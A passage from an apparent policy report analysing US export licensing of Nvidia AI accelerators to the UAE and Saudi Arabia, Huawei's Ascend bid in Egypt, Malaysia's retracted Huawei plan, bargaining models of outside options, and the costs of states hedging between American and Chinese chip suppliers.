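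Humain received its licence on the same day as G42 and for the same number of chips. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was visiting Washington that week. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that Humain had announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips hours before receiving the licence. Elon Musk also announced a 500-megawatt data centre for his company xAI, in partnership with Humain. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia presented a smaller and more definite programme of around 27,000 accelerators and up to 84 megawatts. It was due to start in the last quarter of the year, with large-scale deployments from mid-2027.

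G42 and Humain received identical licences, even though G42 had replaced hardware and sold shares to break with China, while Humain had only promised not to start buying from Huawei. If Washington had matched the licences to the size of each company's concessions, G42 should have received more.

### What was announced and what was delivered

| Project or permission | Quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|
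| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | Announced May 2025 |
| Chip imports to the UAE | Up to 500,000 a year | Reported terms, May 2025 |
| Microsoft's capacity in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | Installed by November 2025, according to Microsoft |
| G42's licence | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Authorised November 2025 |
| Humain's licence | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Authorised November 2025 |
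| Humain's purchases from Nvidia | 600,000 chips | Announced November 2025 |
| Humain's data centre with xAI | 500 MW | Announced November 2025 |
| Humain's programme with Nvidia | About 27,000 accelerators, up to 84 MW | Announced October 2026 |

Only Microsoft's figure counts chips already in place. The licences set a maximum, and the other figures are plans or reported terms.

Humain's latest programme works out at about 3 kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, G42's 35,000 chips would use about 110 megawatts, or a ninth of Stargate UAE's capacity and 2 per cent of the whole campus's. Their power use could be twice as high if the licence counts modules with two accelerators each. The 27,000 accelerators in Humain's programme are less than 5 per cent of the 600,000 it had said it would buy.

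The investment pledges also call for caution. In March 2025 the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion that May and raised the figure to almost $1 trillion in November. Such totals usually combine new projects with purchases that would have happened anyway, and they extend well beyond the term of the president who announced them.

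### Country Group A:5

American export rules sort countries into groups that determine which licence exceptions their buyers can use. Until July 2026, the UAE was in two groups that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats with suspicion, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons and D:4 for missile technology. The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) removed it from both and added it to A:5, a group for close partners.

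Leaving country group D:4 would normally have freed every Emirati chip buyer from the licence requirement for advanced accelerators. That requirement formally applied worldwide, but BIS was enforcing it only for certain country groups, including D:4, and for companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS instead added the UAE to the requirement by name and exempted a list of approved recipients. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* corrects press reports that had described military goods, satellites and advanced chips as simply licence-free for the country.

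The list also determines who can use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), an exception that lets exporters ship many military and dual-use goods without a separate licence for each sale.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips | Goods under STA |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies and armed forces | No licence | Approved |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Approved |
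| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | Not approved |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | Licence required, with a promise of favourable review | Not approved |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence required unless BIS adds them to the list | Not approved unless BIS adds them to the list |

Companies outside the list can apply to join it. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved company may import. For G42 this is a large improvement on a licence for 35,000 chips, because it can plan a data centre without wondering whether the next shipment will be approved.

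The improvement may be temporary. To keep their status, G42 and Core42 must either "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again, and the rule does not define the quoted phrase. A few days after BIS issued the rule, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. Selling shares would give Americans part of the profits but would not necessarily make G42 legally American.

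Saudi Arabia received no such status. It was also in D:4, and the July rule left it there, so Humain still depends on individual licences.

### Four sources of leverage

The Trump administration partly justified its deals by arguing that China would sell chips to the Gulf if the United States did not. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* countered in 2025 that China did not seem able to export anywhere near as many chips as the deals involved. Huawei made offers in the region that year but completed no sales.

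China has a wider presence in the Gulf, but it is limited. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) counts dozens of agreements between Chinese technology companies and Saudi or Emirati partners since 2018, many of them for surveillance and smart-city systems. The largest with a published value is a $206 million joint venture with SenseTime, a facial recognition company. Microsoft invested seven times as much in G42. The Chinese agreements gave Washington reason to worry about technology leaks without providing the Gulf states with another source of computing power.

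Capital is a better-documented source of leverage because it appears in the terms of the deals. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that the Emirati agreement required the UAE to fund AI infrastructure in the United States at least as large and powerful as what it built at home (CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*). Few other buyer states could accept such a condition, so Gulf wealth gave the two countries something to offer that Malaysia or Egypt could not match.

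Emirati money may also have reached people close to the president. MGX used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with Trump's family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. When BIS promised to look favourably on MGX's licence applications, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The order of events does not establish that the investment influenced the rule, and MGX's heavy investment in American AI companies could instead explain the promise.

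Energy and land gave the Gulf states leverage mainly through American companies. An analyst told The Cipher Brief that Amazon, Google and Microsoft saw the Gulf as a source of power and financing that they argued they lacked at home. These companies wanted permission to build there, which gave the UAE allies inside the American political system. Eight of the ten companies on the July list are American. According to Sacks, American cloud companies would own and operate the vast majority of the UAE's computing capacity. The Dutch government had no such allies in its dispute over the MATCH Act.

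Iranian weapons can reach data centres in the Gulf, however, which weakens the region's energy advantage. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes Iranian attacks and stalled chip exports in the months before the July rule. A data centre's owner depends more on Washington if it needs American protection as well as American chips.

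The same conflict increased the UAE's value as a military partner. BIS began its justification of the July rule by citing decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, and credited the UAE with a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also linked the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. The rule eased sales of military equipment as well as chips, which is consistent with it being partly a reward for military help.

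Official reasons are imperfect evidence, because an agency will choose those easiest to defend. BIS also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati direct investment in the United States, a figure that probably includes share portfolios or money not yet spent. Still, security cooperation fits the timing better than the other three explanations, because the war was new. The UAE was rich, had cheap energy and had moved away from Chinese suppliers long before July 2026.

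The change of US president explains the timing of the 2025 agreements better than anything the Gulf states did. Biden had imposed quotas even though their money and energy were available to him too. Those assets became more valuable under a new administration that wanted to sell more chips. This does not mean the assets were unimportant, since many other countries also wanted large numbers of accelerators in 2025 and did not get agreements on this scale.

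### Selling an option instead of using it

In standard bargaining models, an alternative supplier gives a buyer leverage because the buyer could switch to it. G42 and Humain gained access to American chips after promising not to turn to Chinese suppliers. If a Chinese alternative was their source of leverage, they seem to have given it up before the most important negotiations.

The promise makes sense if the Gulf states treated their Chinese ties as something to sell. Suppose a company's relationship with Huawei is worth 10 to the company, and Washington would pay up to 40 to end it. Any price between 10 and 40 leaves both sides better off, and splitting the gain evenly gives a price of 25. The price depends partly on how much Washington fears the relationship, so a state can be paid well for giving up a supplier it would never have relied on. Wagner described this kind of exchange.

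The UAE's two decisions fit this account. It kept Huawei equipment in its national phone network when the reward for removing it was the F-35, because removal would have been expensive and France offered another aircraft. It let G42 drop Chinese hardware when the reward was American chips, because one company's equipment was cheaper to replace and no other supplier could meet G42's needs. Two decisions are limited evidence for a theory, and they differed in other ways, including the companies and US officials involved.

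Once G42 had rebuilt its systems around American technology, it could no longer threaten to stay with Huawei, and the United States could ask for more. Two and a half years after Xiao announced the break with Chinese hardware, the United States demanded that G42 become an American company. This hold-up problem has been mild so far, because G42 gained unlimited imports at the same time and can apply for a new approval if it stays Emirati.

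The UAE also gave up only some of its Chinese ties. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) describes Chinese data centres, telecoms networks and data connections that still operate across the region, and calls the turn towards American partners fragile. It adds that cheap, capable Chinese AI models offer Gulf states another way to avoid dependence on American companies. These models still need chips, so they would reduce dependence on American AI developers more than on American chipmakers. But a government that keeps Huawei in its phone network can still offer to remove it when Washington next wants a concession.

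How much the Chinese ties contributed to each state's access to American chips remains uncertain. Neither state gained large-scale access while its main AI company was still buying from Huawei, so the cases don't show how the United States would have treated a buyer that refused to give up that option. American officials may have treated the promises as a minimum condition for any licence and set the number of chips for other reasons. The identical licences for G42 and Humain support that interpretation.

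### Whether Washington conceded too much

Critics of the agreements think the United States could have asked for more. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* points out that only American companies could supply high-end chips at scale, and argues that Washington should use this to secure concessions and direct Gulf capital towards American priorities. Leber and colleagues similarly found it unclear what the United States had received in return for the July rule.

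Other objections concern security. According to Tom's Hardware, some critics thought Washington had conceded too much when it raised the proposed yearly limit from 100,000 chips to 500,000 without demanding stricter safeguards. After the July rule, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reported fears that G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing, allowing Chinese developers to train models on the chips without moving them from Abu Dhabi.

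The administration replied that the contracts contained strong American security standards and that the deals kept the Gulf within the American technology system. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, called some of the commentary on the July rule inaccurate and said the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He has an interest in saying so, since his company is one of the two Emirati beneficiaries.

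If the reported terms were accurate, four-fifths of the 500,000 chips a year would go to American companies and 100,000 to G42. That weakens the criticism of the 500,000 figure, because the American companies could have put their chips in Texas instead. American ownership also makes it easier for Washington to enforce its rules, although it does not prevent a company from renting capacity to the wrong customer.

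The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) partly answered the concern about Chinese tenants in November 2026. Approval under the July rule does not override controls on how chips are used, so a data centre in Abu Dhabi would fall under the new licence requirement if it supplied large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS also warned in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerated evasion, or downgrade their export status. Under such a downgrade, the UAE could lose the better status it had gained only four months earlier.

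The critics' argument about the bargaining is stronger. Because its alternative was so poor, the UAE should have been willing to concede a great deal for American chips. Washington asked for matching investment, security rules and eventually a change in G42's nationality, which are substantial concessions. Whether it could have asked for more depends on how much the administration also needed the deal, for American exporters' revenue, the campaign against Iran and a visible diplomatic success.

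### The Nvidia affair

*Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigns* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after reports of an extramarital affair with a businesswoman whom American intelligence suspected of spying for China. She reportedly worked for Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, after hearing from senior US officials and concluding that his return posed no risk to national security (*What Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia means for Middle East*, Al-Monitor, 2026).

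Gulf governments had good reason to pay attention because Huang knew their leaders personally, had promoted the idea that every country should own AI infrastructure, and could get Trump to listen to him. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the deals with G42 and Humain rested on agreements between governments and would survive, but would lose some momentum without Huang. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but check more carefully how customers used the chips.

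Huang was away for only 11 days, which left little time to test either prediction. A week after his resignation, EconoTimes' *Nvidia's CEO Transition Puts Gulf Deals and China Strategy in Focus* (2026) found no confirmed change to Nvidia's deals or market share. The UAE kept working with Washington, and three days after the resignation it signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains under Pax Silica (Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026)).

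The larger danger came from Congress, where members who wanted tighter chip controls used the scandal to press for several bills. Hancock reports that Gulf governments worried most that Washington would approve exports more slowly. Events at Nvidia's headquarters and at a company with no ties to the Gulf had made the region's supply less certain, although neither G42 nor Humain had done anything wrong.

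Asharq Al-Awsat's *Fallout From the Nvidia Scandal May Dampen the Exuberance* (2026) reports that rival chipmakers hoped to benefit from Nvidia's troubles. Buying from one of them could protect a Gulf state against a crisis inside Nvidia, and Humain already had an agreement with AMD. But AMD needs the same American licences, and Humain had promised not to buy from Huawei, the main supplier that Washington does not control.

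## Case record: Malaysia and Egypt

Two buyer states have publicly considered AI systems built on Huawei's Ascend chips, Malaysia in May 2025 and Egypt in August 2026. Both plans involved only two or three thousand chips. Malaysia withdrew its announcement within a day. The United States looked for American companies to make Egypt a rival offer, and two weeks after Huawei's bid became public, Egypt announced a large data centre with Nvidia technology. The centre does not seem to be a response to Huawei's bid, although the sequence of events makes it look as if Egypt gained leverage from having an alternative supplier.

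### Malaysia's announcement and retraction

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said her country would run a national AI system on Huawei's chips, with 3,000 of them in place by 2026. David Sacks drew attention to the announcement online. The next day Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei without explanation, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, Bloomberg reported. Stan quotes the investment ministry as promising "full compliance with all applicable export control laws" and reaffirming Malaysia's sovereign right to make its own policies.

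It is unclear how firm the plan was, so Malaysia may have given up very little, but it had a lot to lose. The American licence requirement of 2023 did not cover Malaysia, so companies could ship Nvidia's accelerators to its growing data centre industry without applying for a licence each time. Malaysia was also negotiating over a threatened American tariff of 24 per cent. A few thousand Huawei chips could not have made up for new export restrictions or the tariff.

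There is no sign that Washington rewarded Malaysia for the retraction. G42 got investment and chips after breaking with its Chinese suppliers, but Malaysia only kept what it already had, and not for long. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, and Stan reports that its customs officers seized a $13 million chip shipment in June 2026. The United States still extended its licence requirement to Malaysia in November 2026, for reasons unrelated to Huawei's project.

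### The American guidance on Ascend chips

Six days before Teo's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told the world that buying from Huawei could be illegal. In the press release that ended the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS said it was issuing guidance that "using Huawei Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates U.S. export controls". It soon replaced this with a milder sentence, which said the guidance alerted industry to "the risks of using PRC advanced computing ICs ...". (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China and ICs for integrated circuits.)

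The original wording made any use of an Ascend chip a violation of American law, whereas the revised wording describes a risk that depends on the chip and on what the user knows. The legal basis is General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to buy, use or service an item under American jurisdiction while knowing that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. BIS considers advanced Chinese accelerators likely to fall under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), since Chinese fabs use American tools. If nobody obtained a licence to make a chip, a foreign customer who knows this could violate American law just by running it.

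According to Serrari's *U.S. Tech Giants Move to Counter Huawei’s Egypt AI Bid*, the guidance sets a presumption that three named models, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, raise this problem in specified circumstances. It does not name the newer 950. Serrari is a financial services site and not a strong authority on export law, but its caution seems right. The presumption does not cover the 950, but the argument about American tools could still apply to it.

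BIS could hardly punish a foreign ministry, but it could cut off American goods to the company that runs the ministry's data centre, which would worry any operator that also uses Nvidia's chips. China's commerce ministry made things harder for such companies on 21 May 2025 by warning that anyone who helped enforce the American measure might be breaking Chinese law.

### Huawei's bid in Cairo

Bloomberg revealed Huawei's bid in Egypt on 26 August 2026, citing internal documents and people familiar with it. Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك*, an Arabic version of Bloomberg's article, says that Huawei was responding to a government tender for data centres with military, surveillance and other public-sector uses. Huawei offered 1,408 chips from the Ascend 950 series for a training cloud and another 600 for two inference clusters, and proposed to build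 the whole system in 12 months. The 600 could be 950s or the older 910B, which the American guidance names.

Huawei made the bid with iFlytek, a Chinese speech and surveillance company. The United States put both on a trade blacklist in 2019. Their 102-page presentation offered systems to recognise vehicles and people by checking them against a national population database, along with a single-screen view of activity across a city. One slide carried the insignia of China's Ministry of Public Security.

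Egypt has a use for the computing power. Its second AI strategy aims to raise the information and communications sector to 7.7 per cent of GDP by 2030, according to Adeli's *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (2026). It also has reasons to consider more than the quality of the chips. According to theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target*, finance is the decisive issue, because Egypt has more than $165 billion of external debt and has doubled its currency swap line with China. Egypt would save scarce dollars if it could pay Huawei in Chinese currency. This is an analyst's inference, and neither Huawei nor Egypt has published a price. But there is precedent for favourable financing, since theCUBE also cites a *Wall Street Journal* finding that Chinese state banks had made more than $30 billion of credit available to Huawei's customers.

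When the Trump administration learned of the bid, the State Department contacted Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about forming a group to compete. Microsoft declined to comment, and the other two did not respond to Bloomberg. The department would not say whether federal money was available for Egypt. It pointed instead to an American export promotion programme that was more than a year old and had produced no deals. theCUBE asserts that neither bidder would restrict surveillance uses, but there was no American bid to confirm this for the American side.

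### The data centre announced after Xi's visit

Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on 1 September for his first visit in a decade. The two governments signed 25 agreements (Hamzawy, 2026, *The Two Key Takeaways From Xi’s Egypt Visit*) and agreed to expand cooperation on AI. Neither Hamzawy nor Magdy (2026, *China builds ‘soft power’ with Egypt as Jinping cultivates relationships*) mentions a contract for Huawei.

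A week later Egypt's communications ministry announced the country's first large AI data centre, a $1 billion, 200-megawatt project using Nvidia technology. Nieuws.nl's *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia* (2026) also mentioned Huawei's bid for the tender and the American response, and Lee treated the announcement as a victory for Washington.

The trade press describes a more modest project. On 8 September, Vodafone Business, the Egyptian engineering group Elsewedy Electric, and Cassava Technologies, which runs data centres across Africa, agreed to set up Africa Data Centres Egypt. The venture will start with 20 megawatts over three years and aims to reach 200. According to Tanner's *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt*, the ministry expects it to attract $200 million of foreign investment at first and $1 billion by completion. Vodafone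 and Cassava signed another agreement the same day for an AI centre using Nvidia's chips. Tanner describes this centre as part of the larger venture, while ITWeb Africa's *Egypt unveils major data-centre investment* treats it as a separate project. In either case, the 200 megawatts cover ordinary cloud services and data storage as well as AI.

A billion dollars is too little to fill a site of that size with accelerators. Cassava plans to deploy 12,000 Nvidia processors in five African countries for up to $720 million, according to Techpoint Africa, or as much as $60,000 per processor including the surrounding equipment. If each accelerator needs 3 kilowatts, as in Humain's Saudi programme, 200 megawatts could run about 67,000, which would cost around $4 billion at Cassava's price per processor. Most of the money announced in Cairo will therefore probably go on buildings, power supply and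 conventional computing.

Even so, the AI centre could easily outdo Huawei's offer. At the same rate, a tenth of the first 20 megawatts would run more than 600 Nvidia accelerators, while Huawei's 2,008 chips are equivalent to only a few hundred.

### Whether the bid caused the American offer

Huawei's bid clearly caused the State Department to act. Bloomberg's sources say that the calls to Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft followed the discovery of the proposal, and Egypt had not been a priority for American AI diplomacy before then. The sources are anonymous, but nobody seems to have offered a different account.

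It is much less likely that the bid produced the data centre. Cassava said in March 2025, 17 months before the bid became public, that it would deploy Nvidia's hardware in South Africa and then in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria (Nairametrics, 2025; Semafor, *Cassava Technologies to deploy Nvidia software in South Africa*, 2025). Three companies are also unlikely to have negotiated a venture of this size in the 13 days after Bloomberg's article. They may have known about the bid earlier, though, and the ministry may have timed the signing with Washington or Beijing in mind.

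The announced centre also differs from the tender in who pays and who uses it. The tender is for government systems, while Africa Data Centres Egypt is a private venture whose AI centre will rent computing power to customers. Ministries could be among them, but none of the companies has described the venture as a bid for the government contract. The venture also does not include the American group that the State Department was trying to assemble. Cassava is based in the United Kingdom, and Nvidia's role is to supply technology.

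Lee mentions that the communications minister, Raafat Hendy, met an American consortium shortly before the announcement. Telecompaper's *Egypt meets Heka Data and US consortium over integrated data centre* reports that the consortium came with a company called Heka Data to discuss a different project. Heka Data was not among the signatories on 8 September.

| Date | Project in Egypt | Companies and money |
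|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Cassava's plan for Nvidia hardware in five countries, including Egypt | 12,000 processors, up to $720 million in total |
| June 2026 | Licence for a private data centre | Hassan Allam, about $400 million at first |
| August 2026 | Huawei's bid for the government tender | 2,008 Ascend chips, price unpublished |
| September 2026 | Africa Data Centres Egypt and the Nvidia-based AI centre | Vodafone Business, Cassava and Elsewedy, up to $1 billion |
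| September 2026 | Memorandum with Nvidia, in preparation | No sum reported |
| November 2026 | AI centre in the New Administrative Capital | Aedan Looking Glass and Magnom Properties, $750 million |

A licence reported in Telecompaper's *Egypt signs USD 400 mln data centre deal with Hassan Allam* shows that private money was already going into Egyptian data centres before August 2026. The reasons for the later projects are less clear. *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 24 September that the ministry was preparing a memorandum with Nvidia. In November an American technology company and a Saudi-backed developer announced the $750 million centre (XOL Africa, *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital*, 2026). Huawei's bid may have made American companies notice Egypt, but they may equally have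 been responding to Egypt's own plans for five to seven "mega data centres" (Whitehead, *Egypt Plans Up to Seven ‘Mega Data Centres’, Targets Exports by 2030*, 2026).

None of these projects is known to have brought Egypt a lower price, American public money or a promise of export licences. All exports of advanced American accelerators to Egypt still need the US government's permission. Egypt has gained attention so far, but it is too early to say whether it will gain better terms.

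Delivery is uncertain too. The Vodafone venture had reported no construction milestones or customers by 7 November, according to *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (Williams, 2026). Williams considers electricity the main risk and notes that Cassava began deploying its South African system nine months late.

The government tender still seems to be open. Egypt had announced no decision by 8 September, according to Thompson (2026), and appears not to have awarded it to Huawei or anyone else by early December.

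### The two bargaining rules in Egypt

Huawei's contract is an outside option for Egypt, because Egypt gets nothing from it until Egypt signs. Suppose an American project would create a gain of 100 to divide, and Huawei's would be worth 30 to Egypt after allowing for its weaker chips and legal risk. Egypt can expect 50 from an even split with the Americans. It would not give up 50 for 30, so under the outside-option principle Huawei's contract should not change Egypt's share of the American deal.

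Nash's rule gives a different answer if something could end the American talks before they succeed, such as a deadline after which Egypt must award the contract to Huawei, its only bidder. Egypt would then get 30. The United States would face a Huawei showcase in the Middle East, which it might count as a loss of 40. Splitting the remaining gain evenly gives Egypt 85. If Washington did not care about Huawei's success, Egypt would get 65. So 20 of the 35 points Egypt gains come from American fear of the alternative, and the other 15 come from the alternative's value to Egypt.

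This may be why 2,008 chips attracted so much attention. Washington wanted to prevent a first export of Ascend chips, regardless of how useful they would be to Egypt. But the effect depends on time pressure. Neither side had confirmed a decision date in August, and the months since suggest Egypt can wait. The longer it can wait, the more the case resembles the first example, in which the bid is worth nothing as a threat.

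Both rules also assume that the parties are already negotiating. American AI companies had not treated Egypt as much of a market before August, so there may have been no American offer to improve. Neither rule measures the benefit of starting a negotiation.

The Americans are also hard to treat as one party, because the loss of 40 would fall on the US government, while Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft would have to make the offer. An order for a few hundred processors means little to Nvidia. Unless the government subsidises the project or eases the licences, its fear of Huawei gives the companies no reason to charge Egypt less.

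### Why Washington competed in Egypt

| | Malaysia, May 2025 | Egypt, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips | 3,000 planned by 2026 | 2,008 offered within 12 months |
| Stage | Announced as a decision | Bid in an open tender |
| Access to American accelerators | No licence needed | Licence needed since 2023 |
| American response | Objected | Sought a competing bid |
| Outcome by December 2026 | Announcement withdrawn | No award reported |

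Washington responded to the Malaysian project with pressure rather than a counteroffer. The simplest explanation is that pressure was easier to apply in Malaysia than in Egypt. Malaysia already had the access to American chips that a counteroffer would have included, so Washington only had to leave Malaysian officials unsure whether they would keep it. Egypt was buying few American accelerators and already needed a licence for them, so threatening to withhold them would have made Huawei's offer look better.

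The form of the two plans probably mattered as well. Egypt had issued a tender, which invites rivals to bid and gives them time to prepare. Malaysia's deputy minister presented a decision, so anyone who wanted a different outcome would have had to get the government to reverse it.

American policy had also changed. In May 2025 the Trump administration had just abandoned the Diffusion Rule and had no programme for promoting AI exports. By August 2026 it had one and needed a success. Adeli argues that the administration had come to negotiate access to advanced chips country by country, with the UAE as its model. Under such a policy, a state with no standing in Washington needs a way to start a negotiation, such as a Chinese bid.

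Finally, Egypt was unusually valuable in the late summer of 2026. The war with Iran had disrupted the Strait of Hormuz and made the Suez Canal an important alternative route for energy, as Magdy reports. China and Egypt had just held an air exercise, and Xi was about to visit. Egypt has also spent years making it plausible that it would buy from either side. The Belfer Center (2026) describes its diplomacy as "strategic partnership without strategic alignment". These differences all favored Egypt, so two cases cannot show which mattered most.

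### Whether other states could do the same

theCUBE names Nigeria, Pakistan, Indonesia, Vietnam and Morocco as countries considering similar deals, though it gives no source. Huawei could probably supply several of them if the orders stayed small, since ten orders of Egypt's size would take about a fifth of its reported production goal for the 950DT.

American attention is likely to run out sooner. Washington was worried about Egypt partly because the sale would be a first export, and later sales would matter less once one government had bought the chips. A telephone call to Nvidia also takes little effort, so if no American bid appears in Cairo, other governments will have good reason to discount the next such call. American projects have failed before for practical reasons. theCUBE reports that Microsoft's $1 billion project in Kenya collapsed in May 2026 for lack of electricity.

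A state that wants only an ordinary data centre has a stronger Chinese alternative, but Washington has less reason to compete for it. Chinese companies won a $290 million contract in November for a national disaster recovery facility in Algeria, according to MEED's *Chinese firms win $290m Algeria data centre deal* (2026). Brazil has avoided choosing between China and the United States by building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American. This costs more than playing one bidder against the other, but Brazil does not have to convince anyone that it might switch.

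Washington's rules may create more cases like Egypt's. Since November 2026, most advanced accelerators sent to Malaysia and Indonesia have needed a licence unless the recipient is American-owned. Local companies' access is therefore less secure than Malaysian companies' access was in May 2025, so they have less to lose if Washington cuts it off. If Huawei again offered Malaysia 3,000 chips, the government might still refuse because American cloud companies remain important to the economy, but an American warning alone would be less persuasive than it was the first time.

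## Evidence on the costs of hedging

Brazil's two supercomputers, one American and one Chinese, are an example of *hedging*, or keeping working ties with both rival powers to avoid depending on either. In the formal models, even a small second supplier can protect a state from much of the pressure on it, but the models leave out most of the expense and risk of keeping one. Extra engineers are a yearly expense, while retaliation may never happen or may stop a factory within weeks. There is much better evidence on the losses that export controls impose on companies than on the cost of running two kinds of accelerator.

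### Running two hardware systems

Most AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, an open-source framework. PyTorch passes each calculation to software from the chip's maker, which is CUDA for Nvidia and CANN for Huawei. A program that uses only common operations may need few changes to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, because Huawei provides an adapter between PyTorch and CANN. Moving a program is much harder if its developers have written their own *kernels*, small programs that control how a chip carries out one calculation. Engineers have to rewrite these for the other chip, check that the model still gives the same answers, and adjust the code until it runs fast enough. They have to repeat some of this work whenever the model or either company's software changes.

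Training is harder than inference to move off Nvidia's chips. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. This was one attempt on older chips, and AI coding tools have probably made kernels easier to rewrite since then. But DeepSeek has some of China's best engineers, and few government ministries in other countries could assemble a team as skilled.

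Much of the expense of a second chip system does not depend on its size. Suppose a government needs 30 extra engineers to keep its programs working on Ascend chips, at $200,000 each a year. The team costs $6 million a year whether it supports 2,000 chips or 100,000, which is $3,000 per chip in the first case and $60 in the second. The small second supplier that looks attractive in the bargaining models is therefore the most expensive kind per chip. A government can save money by giving the second system one stable task, such as running a single language model for public services, but the system would then be less useful as a replacement if American supply stopped.

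The second supplier can also become hard to leave. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) notes that European competition authorities have identified switching costs and poor interoperability as possible sources of lock-in for AI customers. A ministry that has trained its staff on Huawei's CANN software and bought its networking equipment would need Huawei for updates and spare parts. It would then depend on two companies, and each could raise prices for work that only its system can do.

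### Removing a supplier later

A hedging state may have to remove its Chinese equipment, perhaps because Washington demands this in exchange for something else, as it did in the F-35 talks with the UAE. The cost of removing Huawei equipment from Western phone networks gives some idea of how expensive that could be.

In September 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, estimated that small carriers would need about $1.8 billion to replace equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. Congress provided $1.9 billion. By 2022 the FCC put the cost of the claims it had received at $4.98 billion, partly because Congress had since allowed larger carriers to apply. The FCC could therefore pay carriers only about 40 per cent of what they were due, and Congress did not make up the difference until December 2024.

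The British government told Parliament in July 2020 that its restrictions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion in total and delay the country's 5G network by two to three years. BT, one of the main operators, put its own cost at about £500 million. Operators have until the end of 2027 to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks. In 2022 the government gave them 11 more months to remove it from the network core, the central systems that route calls and data.

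To replace its equipment, a phone company has to send crews to thousands of masts while keeping its customers connected, whereas the accelerators in an AI data centre stand in a few buildings. Accelerators also lose their value quickly. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) assumes that AI hardware loses about 40 per cent of its value a year. At that rate, a $100 million cluster would be worth only $22 million after three years, while phone equipment bought for the same amount and written off evenly over ten years would still be worth $70 million. A government that can wait three years before removing Huawei's chips would therefore lose fairly little on the hardware.

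Finding a new supplier would be harder, however, than it was for European 5G operators, who could turn to Ericsson and Nokia without US approval. A state that removes its Ascend chips will usually want American ones, which may need a licence, and it will have to move its software. The 5G figures therefore probably overstate the hardware cost, and they are of little use for estimating the cost of changing suppliers and moving software.

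### The Nexperia dispute

The dispute over Nexperia is the clearest recent case of Chinese retaliation against a seller state, although the company does not make AI chips. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which are cheap but go into almost every car. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019.

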